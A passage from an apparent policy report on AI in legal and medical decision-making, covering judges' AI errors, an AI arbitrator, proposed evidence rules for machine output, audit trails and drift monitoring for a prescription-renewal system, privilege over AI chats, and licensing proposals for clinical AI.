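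The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the judges' remedies. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printout of each cited case attached. A reviewer who reads the printouts would find the kind of false quotation that appeared in Neals's opinion, but would miss most of the errors in Wingate's own order, which concerned the parties and the evidence. The reviewer therefore also needs to check the draft against the case file.

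Judge Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and orders. But an earlier ban had already failed to stop an intern from using it. Neals said the intern's law school prohibited it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Other judges quoted in the article would rather embrace the technology.

American guidance is less specific than the English document. The federal courts' administrative office issued interim advice on 31 July 2025 and described it to the Senate committee as "general, non-technical suggestions". States are still setting up their own arrangements. On 24 November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee to develop safeguards and recommend training and oversight.

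### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute, and courts usually enforce the result. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, is much less worried about machines deciding disputes there than in court. He reasons that parties who can choose their procedure and governing law can also choose a machine to decide.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, has gone part of the way. Since late 2025 it has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who are content for the decision to rest on documents alone. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and the law firm Gowling WLG describe the process:

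1. Both parties upload their arguments and evidence.
2. The software summarises the factual and legal arguments on each claim, and the parties confirm that it has understood them.
3. It identifies the main issues and writes an account and analysis of the case, which the parties can validate or edit.
4. It drafts an award, meaning the decision that will bind them.
5. A human arbitrator, trained by the AAA, reviews the draft along with the parties' feedback, revises it where necessary, and issues the award.

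The best feature of this design is that the parties can correct the software before it drafts anything. If it matched a £200 transfer to the wrong job, the builder who received the money would probably notice. But the draft award goes to the arbitrator, so she alone has to catch any mistake that first appears there, such as too much weight on one document. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke stresses that every award requires human judgment and a human signature, but the trials in medicine suggest that a professional who starts from a finished draft will miss some of its errors. The AAA could measure this by having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

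A missed error matters more in arbitration than in court, because courts seldom overturn an award just for getting the facts or the law wrong. Vos suggests two ways to challenge a faulty AI award, though he calls a challenge only theoretically possible. The loser could argue under England's Arbitration Act 1996 that the other side procured the award in a way that was contrary to public policy, or resist enforcement on a similar ground in the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign awards.

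The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, so it may repeat past arbitrators' habits, good and bad. The AAA forecasts that it will cut costs by at least 35% and time by 20% to 25%. The system had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), and no award appears to have been reported since. Nobody outside the AAA can therefore say how often its arbitrators change the system's drafts.

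The AAA planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute, and the parties' consent could become less meaningful as it spreads. Vos cites some 60 million eBay disputes a year, which he doubts that humans decide, as a sign that people will accept machine decisions. But eBay's users accept its standard terms and usually have little at stake. Two building firms that agree to use the AI arbitrator have made a real choice, but a homeowner may not have if the clause is on page nine of a builder's contract.

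### Precedent or sympathy

The best-known comparison of AI and human judges found that the AI followed the law more strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, in which the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it, and the case materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, though the defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question.

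Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original experiment, reported in 2016 that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. Human judges, too, can give reasons that omit a factor that apparently affected the result.

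The experiment compared only 15 judges with 16, which leaves a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way, so it could have missed a considerable effect of precedent on the judges. The GPT-4o results have a different weakness, because running one model many times is more like questioning one judge repeatedly than questioning 31 judges.

A columnist quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* thought the result showed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Fallibility seems the better explanation for routine work in the lower courts. Trial judges have to follow binding precedent, and it is unfair to treat a likeable defendant better than an unlikeable one who did the same thing. For example, if a plumber files a claim after the legal deadline, it should fail however hard he worked.

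But Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately used a weak precedent, which a judge could properly have given little weight. A model that follows a weak precedent as firmly as a binding one is making a legal mistake, even if it looks disciplined. The law also develops partly because judges decline to extend old decisions to new situations, which is one of Vos's reasons for keeping human judges. Sympathy can be relevant too. Judges are supposed to consider the offender's character at sentencing, so a model that ignored it would be wrong.

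The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o was applying the law or just copying the last decision. A better test would vary the precedent's authority, making it binding in one version, foreign in another and overruled in a third. It would also sometimes add a fact that legally distinguishes the new case from the precedent. A competent judge would follow the binding precedent, weigh the foreign one, disregard the overruled one and notice the new fact. The smaller models that Sadhu and colleagues tested often kept their verdict when the governing law changed, so models may also differ in how closely they follow legal authority.

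A court could test whether irrelevant, sympathetic details influenced an AI system's decision by deleting them and running the case again, which it can't do with a judge. However, a court system that used one model everywhere would repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Human judges disagree with one another, and these disagreements often lead to appeals.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, conclude that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them. But Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for narrower tasks such as working out what a contract term means.

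### When AI output is the evidence

A party can also offer AI output to prove a fact, such as a face match from a security camera. If an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already requires her to show that her methods are reliable. The problem arises when there is no expert. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

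Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters found too broad. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft, which covers AI output offered without an expert if Rule 702 would apply to the same opinion from a human witness. The party offering the output would have to give notice and show that the output passes a four-part reliability test.

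Suppose the Utah patient sues over her stroke in federal court, and a technician for the defence presents a model's estimate that the missed tablets made no difference. The table applies the draft test to that estimate.

| The party must show that the output | In the stroke case |
|---|---|
| Will help the judge or jury | It addresses a medical question that jurors couldn't answer for themselves |
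| Rests on sufficient facts or data | The model had her blood pressure history, not just a list of drugs dispensed |
| Comes from reliable principles and methods | Tests on similar patients found few errors |
| Applies them reliably to the case | The technician used the tested version for the purpose it was tested on |

The technician probably couldn't establish the last three points. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and would accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. In its note, the committee also tells judges to consider which records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to the system.

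Under the note, judges should usually exclude output that nobody can explain, but an expert could get it admitted by describing the training and showing a low error rate in validation studies. This is close to London's view that good testing can stand in for an explanation, and it usefully lets an opponent challenge the tests. Once the judge has admitted the output, however, the party could show it to the jury without calling the expert, and nobody can cross-examine software. The note suggests that the judge warn jurors that machines make mistakes, but like the warnings in *Loomis*, this would give them no guidance on how far to discount the result.

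Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. Some saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would make it easier to introduce such evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

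Bellin would instead use the rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements made outside court because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. The committee thinks this rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and software can't be cross-examined. But the inability to cross-examine software seems a better reason to exclude its output than to admit it.

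The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule, and its parent committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee arranged an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary and on a draft rule about deepfakes, which are convincing AI forgeries. Under that draft, a party who alleges a forgery must first produce some evidence of it, and the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not genuine. Only 15 judges in a survey had dealt with the issue.

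Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now slowly moving toward shelving the AI rulemaking project. In December 2026 federal judges therefore still had only the existing rules, which let them exclude evidence if the risk that it will mislead substantially outweighs its value.

Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis. His case was in a state court, and even in federal courts the rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing. A federal judge could therefore consider a risk score when choosing a sentence, even if the score was too unreliable to put before a jury.

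## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

In December 2026 an investigator looks into a prescription that software renewed eight months earlier. The patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. A hospital had just put her on spironolactone as well, a diuretic that can push potassium to dangerous levels in people who take lisinopril, and in May she collapsed with an irregular heartbeat. The investigator wants to know why the software renewed the lisinopril anyway, and why the doctor who checked the renewal agreed. (The case is fictional.)

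Asking the model can't show an outsider how the system reached a particular conclusion, because the model has no memory of the case and would generate a plausible explanation from whatever details it was given. The outsider needs an audit trail, a stored record from which to reconstruct the process.

### What the record has to contain

A full record of the renewal might look like this.

| Stored item | Record for 9 April 2026 | Question that fails without it |
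|---|---|---|
| Input as received, 10:38:02 | "Lisinopril 20. Also a new water tablet from the hospital, spiro something" | Did the patient mention the new drug? |
| Documents retrieved, 10:38:05 | Copies of her dispensing history (no spironolactone) and the interaction list dated 2 March | What could the system have known that morning? |
| Instructions, in force from 30 March | Full text, including "match unclear names to the closest drug" | Did the developer tell the model to guess? |
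| Model and version, in use from 30 March | Exact versions of the model and the coded rules | Which other patients faced the same fault? |
| Settings, 10:38:05 | Temperature 0.7 | Would the same input always give this answer? |
| Extracted facts, 10:38:09 | "Other medicines: hydrochlorothiazide" | Where did the mistake enter? |
| Reasoning trace, 10:38:12 | Supplier's summary only | What did the model write before it answered? |
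| Output, 10:38:14 | "Renew for 90 days. No interactions found" | What did the system decide? |
| Human review, 10:51:40 to 10:51:52 | Doctor saw the extracted facts and the output, and approved | Could the doctor have caught the mistake? |
| Action, 10:51:53 | Order reached the pharmacy | When could somebody still have stopped it? |

The patient did report the new drug. The model turned "spiro something" into hydrochlorothiazide, a different diuretic that doctors often combine with lisinopril, and the interaction check then passed. The doctor spent 12 seconds on a screen that repeated the mistake and didn't show the patient's own words.

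If a system stored only the extracted facts and the output, the investigator would conclude the opposite, that the patient had never mentioned spironolactone. The record in the first row is therefore the most important one for a deployer to keep. The reasoning trace matters less, because it may not show how the model actually reached its output and the supplier may withhold it.

In July 2026 Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press for preserved records of AI-assisted care, including what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. That list is a good start, but it omits the system's version and instructions. Without those, the investigator could explain this patient's injury but couldn't search for other patients whose drug names the same software had guessed.

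The company under investigation usually holds the record, so the investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited it. The company can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit it with an outside party on the day of the decision. A hash can't reveal what the company failed to record.

### Why running the case again can mislead

Once the investigator has the record, they may want to run the same input through the software again. A different answer wouldn't show that the record is wrong.

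Language models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word, and at higher values it chooses less likely words more often. Suppose the model misreads "spiro something" 30% of the time. A single rerun would miss the error 70% of the time, while 20 reruns would have less than a 0.1% chance of missing it. But if the misreading happens only 1% of the time, 20 reruns would miss it 82% of the time.

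Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same answer each time. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one request to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. The team made all 1,000 answers identical by rewriting parts of the calculation, which slowed the model down. A clinic that rents a model over the internet can't make those changes itself.

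The model may also have changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 by asking whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The researchers could compare the two because OpenAI offered dated versions, but an application set to use the latest model switches versions without anyone at the clinic deciding to.

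Changes in the source data are the easiest cause to overlook. By December the patient's dispensing history includes spironolactone. If the investigator reruns the case with a live connection to the database, the software will find the drug and refuse the renewal, and it will appear to have worked correctly the first time.

Each remedy covers part of the problem. A deployer can require a fixed model version in its contract, but suppliers retire old versions, and only a deployer with its own copy of the model can keep one indefinitely. It can store the retrieved documents rather than links to them, because the content behind a link may change. It can also run the case many times and report how often each answer appears, which estimates how the system tended to answer. The stored output is still the only evidence of what the system did on 9 April.

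Coded rules like LawFairy's are much easier to replay. An investigator could reproduce a refusal exactly if the firm had kept the code from the day of the decision, but today's code may correctly give a different answer if the law has changed since.

### How long the records must last

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face matching, where logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Developers of medical and court systems have to work out for themselves which events to record.

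Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, developers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains. According to datenschutz notizen, developers must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give the logs to the authorities on request. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, don't apply yet.

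The Act's six-month minimum would have been too short for the fictional patient, whose investigator arrived after eight months. A clinic that deleted everything after six months could still break the Act, because it would have to show that this period suited the purpose of a system that prescribes. It is safer to keep records for as long as someone could sue. In Utah, a patient generally has two years to sue after discovering a medical injury, and no more than four years after the treatment.

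Medical record law usually requires records to be kept longer than the Act's minimum. American states set their own periods, and the NHS in England generally keeps adult hospital records for eight years after treatment ends. Those rules were written for notes, letters and test results, and it is often unclear whether they cover an AI system's instructions or retrieved documents. A clinic can therefore keep the note saying "lisinopril renewed" for years while its software supplier deletes everything that would explain the decision. The clinic can check for this in an afternoon by picking a year-old decision at random and asking the supplier for all ten items.

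American federal privacy law gives patients a right to see the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, normally within 30 days. That wording arguably covers an AI system's inputs and outputs. But the law applies only to providers that carry out certain transactions electronically, mainly insurance billing, so a service that takes only direct payment may not be covered. Utah's decision to exempt Doctronic from the telehealth record duty matters more because the federal law may not apply.

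### Changing the system without losing track of it

Makers of AI medical devices want to update them often, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can describe future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the updates it covers without another application, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan contains the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

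For an FDA-authorised renewal system, a plan might let the developer set the blood pressure cut-off for referral anywhere between 95 and 105. Before each change, the developer would rerun a fixed set of old cases, including patients who should never have had an automatic renewal, and abandon the change if the system missed more of those patients than before. The impact assessment would estimate how many patients would lose a doctor's check with the cut-off at 95.

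Such a plan suits changes that the developer can foresee and control. The developer can do neither with a supplier's unannounced update to the underlying model, so it still needs a fixed model version. A product outside FDA review has no such plan to follow. When Doctronic's co-founder spoke of tuning the system to approve more renewals, the safeguards had to come from the company and its contract with Utah.

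### Auditing a clinical system

Unlike an investigation, which explains one record, an audit looks for patterns across many. In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Liu, Glocker and colleagues adapt a general auditing method by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues to medicine. They illustrate it with software that finds hip fractures on X-rays.

1. **Scoping.** The auditor writes down what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and which outcomes are unacceptable. The hip software should get patients admitted and operated on sooner.
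2. **Mapping.** The auditor lists how the software and the work around it could fail, and ranks the risks. In the hip audit, each got 1 to 4 for severity (4 could injure or kill) and 1 to 4 for frequency (4 meant several times a day).
3. **Collecting material.** This includes test cases, a description of the data, past evaluations, and the model or a way to run it.
4. **Testing.** The auditor reads through the errors for common features, measures performance in subgroups and tries inputs chosen to make the system fail.
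5. **Reflection.** The people responsible decide whether to retrain the system, restrict it, add human review or withdraw it, and plan the next audit.

The hip software was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. While reading the errors, the auditor noticed an unusual number of patients with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease. Somebody then had to go back and label every such hip in the dataset, which showed that the software was wrong in half of them. The proposed response was to monitor these patients more closely and possibly exclude them. Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions can leave some groups with worse care.

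Liu and colleagues also count a right answer as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed route, because the flaw signals future mistakes. Their example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. It had partly learned to recognise the drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so it did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

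A hospital can do most of this auditing without the developer's trade secrets. Liu and colleagues consider the training data a low priority, and think that running new cases and examining the outputs provides most of what access to the code would. Finding out which outputs were wrong is harder, because nobody routinely establishes the right answer in daily care. Auditors then have to rely on complaints and reports of harm, which miss many errors. The method also doesn't specify who should do the audit, and few people have both the clinical and the technical skills it requires.

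In 2023, Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing language models in three layers: the company that develops the model, the model before release, and each application built on it. A clinic can realistically audit only the third. Its audit of a prescription renewal system should include subgroups for people who misspell drug names or write in a second language, since the usual breakdown by age and sex would not identify them.

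### Watching for drift

A system that passed its audit can get worse because the model or the patients change, which people in the field call drift. A well-known example from spring 2020 is a sepsis alarm made by Epic, a large supplier of health record software. Andrew Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 American hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after their first Covid-19 cases. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients in the second period but 43% more alerts a day, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off that April because the pandemic had changed its patients and the alerts had become spurious.

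Staff could tell from the count that something had changed, but some of the extra alerts may have been right, because Covid patients were often very ill. Staff had to look at patients to find out. A renewal clinic can more easily tell a change in its software from a change in its patients by running the same 200 old cases every night. The software has changed if the answers to those cases change. If only the live figures change, the clinic should look at its patients.

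Small services will struggle to detect drift in live figures. Suppose a system normally refers 28% of requests to a doctor. With 1,000 requests a week, the weekly share would rarely fall outside 24% to 32% by chance. With 100 a week, the range is about 15% to 41%, so referrals could fall by a third without being distinguishable from chance variation.

Liu and colleagues recommend "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance that everybody agrees on in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital takes it out of use immediately. Nolla's automatic return to prior review in Utah works on the same principle. But the hospital needs staff who can take over the work that day, because sudden withdrawal can harm patients too.

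### Who may see the records

The details that let an investigator reconstruct a decision also reveal private information about the patient. A deployer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the complete record and using a copy without names for routine monitoring, although a rare illness alone can identify somebody. Under European law, a patient can often have her data erased, but not data that the clinic needs for legal claims. A company may also have to hand over stored logs in a dispute that has nothing to do with the people in them. McGrath North (2026) describes a ruling that OpenAI must provide 20 million chat logs to the plaintiffs in a copyright case.

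Developers may resist disclosure on grounds of trade secrecy. Courts can address this by letting the other side's expert inspect the material under a confidentiality order. A New Jersey appeals court did this in *State v. Pickett* in 2021, giving a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA-matching software. Loomis got no comparable access to the formula that scored him. Under the EU's new product liability directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, with protection for secrets, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses.

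Contracts with AI vendors can block access to records before any court is involved. Public Citizen's letter cites scholarship finding that some vendors reserve broad protections for themselves while patients face substantial barriers to getting the records that would explain what happened. A hospital should secure the right to export complete records, including after the contract ends, because a patient can't get records from the hospital if only the vendor holds them.

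### Whether AI records in legal work are privileged

A law firm's records may help an opponent. The two main protections in American law are attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work-product rule, which covers material prepared for litigation. Lawyers' own prompts are fairly well protected. Arnold & Porter (2026) cite a 2025 ruling that protected investigative prompts written by lawyers in a case against Anthropic. Courts have differed on whether the parties' own chats are protected.

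| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York, February | Criminal defendant, without his lawyer's direction | Not protected |
| *Warner*, federal court, Michigan, February | Claimant representing herself | Protected |
| *Tate Group*, Texas Business Court, June | Head of a company that had lawyers | Chats protected, but not the documents he had shared |
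| *Assini*, New York state court, June | Defendant representing himself | Protected |

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors see 31 documents that Heppner had made with a public AI tool, because the tool wasn't a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, and no lawyer had told him to use it. Proskauer reported that the judge in Warner's case refused the defendants' request for everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. A Texas court distinguished *Heppner* because the state's rule covers material that a party prepares for litigation, even without a lawyer's involvement. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that two June rulings rejected the idea that using a commercial AI service automatically gives up protection. These are all trial-court decisions, and an opponent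 can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need.

The difference between *Heppner* and the others makes some sense, because people who represent themselves have to do the preparation a lawyer would otherwise do. But it means that in some courts, a client who has a lawyer and uses a chatbot on his own is worse off than a person without a lawyer.

The rule is stricter for expert witnesses. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, relied on an assistant who used GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts as part of her method. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reported that the group objected that the prompts no longer existed. In November the district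 judge upheld the order and added that an expert's report has to disclose the basis for her opinions, which included the prompts, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The group has until 18 December to comply. The ruling is sound, because a prompt that excluded unhelpful documents would bias the selection the expert read, and the other side could discover this only from the prompt.

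In *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026, a Colorado federal court allowed confidential case documents into an AI tool only if the contract bars the provider from training on them and gives the user a right to have them deleted, according to *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026). A firm can meet these conditions and still keep records by storing its own copy of the prompts and answers before the provider deletes its copy.

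In England, the tribunal remark about ChatGPT in the SRA's warning notice comes from the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, the judge also said that putting client documents into the tool waives privilege, but that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot don't carry these risks. The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that lawyers should read the remark in light of what happens to an uploaded document. That seems the better test, because even a closed tool gives little protection if its contract lets the provider share what it holds. Until a higher court settles the point, a solicitor who wants a usable record of AI-assisted work should keep it with the client's file and read the tool's terms before uploading anything.

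## Licensing or certifying an AI expert

Utah negotiates a separate, time-limited contract with each company that wants its software to prescribe. AI licensure would replace these contracts with standing rules. Any applicant who met a published standard could do a defined professional job until a regulator withdrew permission. The most detailed proposals are American and medical, and they differ on whether to license a single function (such as renewing prescriptions for blood pressure tablets), an AI system, or the company that runs it. The choice largely determines whom a regulator can punish and whom an injured patient can sue.

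Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted "sandboxes" for health care AI by June 2026, and seven more states had bills pending, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a presentation by a lawyer for the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). These sandboxes allow limited trials like Utah's, and a company that does well in one will eventually want more permanent authorization.

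### Two plans built on a doctor's career

Bressman and his co-authors compare generative AI with American medicine in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced quack remedies and doctors with very uneven training. States responded by licensing doctors. Under a similar scheme for AI, as summarised by Penn LDI, a system would pass national examinations in the functions it was meant to perform, then work under supervision in accredited health systems. Its licence would list those functions, the patients it could serve and how independently it could act. Ideally a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA would still assess products before sale, sparing developers 50 separate state applications, and state medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline.

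Each hospital would then decide what the licensed system could do on its wards, as it already does for surgeons. A committee would check the system on local patients and could switch it off if results fell below agreed thresholds. This is the most practical part of the plan, because a hospital can start without waiting for Congress.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the licensing approach in JAMA in April 2026 for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In their opening, which appears in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they treat the shortage of clinicians and the progress of AI as one policy problem. Bergman told Penn LDI that helping existing doctors see more patients can't fill a gap of tens of thousands of doctors. In his view, only software that works with little or no supervision adds capacity.

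His example is a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. To work there, an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialist exam. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover defined tasks in that clinic and would expire after a year or two. It might let the system take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Under those limits, the clinic would still need a prescriber, so the plan would relieve the shortage more slowly than he suggests.

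Bergman's proposal would require Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department, funded by developers' fees. The office's certificates would bind the states, but the states would still control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. This division could undo the scheme, because a state could require a doctor to approve every AI decision, which would remove most of the federal certificate's value without invalidating it.

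### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would license the company. Earlier versions of its model bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), and the institute posted its latest revision in September. The August version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), has these steps:

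1. The company applies with proof of malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, background checks on its main owners, a doctor as medical director, and a plan for its patients and their records if it closes.
2. The director of the state's licensing division has 30 days to ask for anything missing and another 90 days to decide, or 120 if an ethics board must review the plan.
3. The company receives a provisional licence, normally for two years. The director may limit the area, the number of patients or the conditions it treats, and may require doctors to check a set number of cases first.
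4. A full licence follows if the service performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider. Strong results can shorten the two years.

If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. The licence lasts until the director decides on the application, up to a maximum of 90 days. This limit makes the rule milder, but a company could still treat patients for three months based only on its own sworn statement. The institute argues for a deadline because delay also harms people, since patients without a doctor go untreated while an application is pending. A fairer default might give an overdue application priority, or let the company start with a doctor approving every case.

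The bill also makes new limits hard to adopt. A rule that materially restricted AI providers would require substantial evidence of a risk to patients and six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block it. Loosening a rule does not require six votes. The governor appoints the board's members and can dismiss them at will. Four seats go to clinicians, one to the public and four to people with expertise in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety.

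Much depends on how the bill defines "supervised" AI, which may diagnose or treat under a human provider "who retains intervening ability". This doesn't require anyone to read the decision before it takes effect. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a more useful boundary. The important step on its five-level scale is from software that acts only after a person has authorised the particular case to software that acts within set limits without such approval. Utah's prescription trial would cross that boundary when prior review ends, yet the bill could class the system as supervised both before and after. Liu and Liu would classify each task together with its action and surrounding workflow, and record the conditions under which permission holds.

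The institute argues that without a licensing route, companies will release unregulated consumer apps. But its bill exempts advice on chronic, preventive and non-critical conditions, even when software gives that advice directly to a patient, so it would not add any protection for the Utah patient who asks a general chatbot whether to stay on her dose.

Companies would have to keep an unalterable copy of each version of their system, including its decision logic and instructions, for two years so that an auditor could replay a decision. This wouldn't cover components the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which in many products processes what the patient typed.

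Parts of the bill improve on existing arrangements. It would ban paid advertising during a consultation and let the state audit whether a service sends patients to its owner's pharmacy unusually often. It would also require a company that closes to transfer its patients' data to a designated successor within 72 hours.

| Question | Bressman and co-authors | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Cicero Institute |
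|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the licence? | An AI system, for listed functions | An AI system, for defined tasks in one setting | A company |
| On what evidence? | Examinations, then supervised practice in accredited centres | At least the median human exam score, then supervised practice | Results at least as good as a prudent human provider's |
| Who decides? | Ideally a federal board | A federal office | A state licensing director |
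| How does it stay valid? | Yearly retest and performance reports | Renewal every year or two | Yearly performance reports |
| What discipline? | Probation, forced fixes, suspension, revocation | Enforcement by the states | Fines, restrictions, suspension, revocation |
| Who answers for an error? | Clinician and institution at first, developer as autonomy grows | The deploying institution carries much of it | The company, with a partial cap on damages during the trial |

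### What doctors and their regulators want

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026, which covers AI agents that take over clinical tasks, would authorise the function an agent performs. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that it requires evidence before an agent performs such a task and good performance afterwards, and that it addresses what the agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote that Nonalgorithmic quotes states that this is "not licensure to practice medicine".

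A month later the AMA repeated the point in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, whose full headline includes the answer "Not AI". An accompanying press release distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The two positions are compatible because software can be permitted to perform a task without holding a doctor's general licence. A narrow permission is also easier to test, and patients are less likely to mistake it for a promise of human judgement.

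The distinction could backfire, however, because medical boards regulate the practice of medicine and, as BOC notes, get their authority from state statute. If software that renews a prescription isn't practising medicine, a board may have no power over it, and the legislature will have to put somebody else in charge, as the Cicero bill does. The AMA's wording protects the title of doctor, but it would need a matching law to give boards authority over software that does the work of one.

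Some AMA members wanted to go further and submitted a resolution to the AMA (2026) in March, seeking model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The federation represents the state boards and doesn't license anyone itself, but it can influence all the boards at once through model guidelines.

The position of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has changed with the technology. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) dealt mainly with clinicians who use AI and kept them accountable for that use. In May 2026, FSMB announced a workgroup to focus particularly on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (FSMB, 2026). The workgroup's remit included services sold directly to patients, informed consent, documentation and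 the standard of care that should apply to an AI tool.

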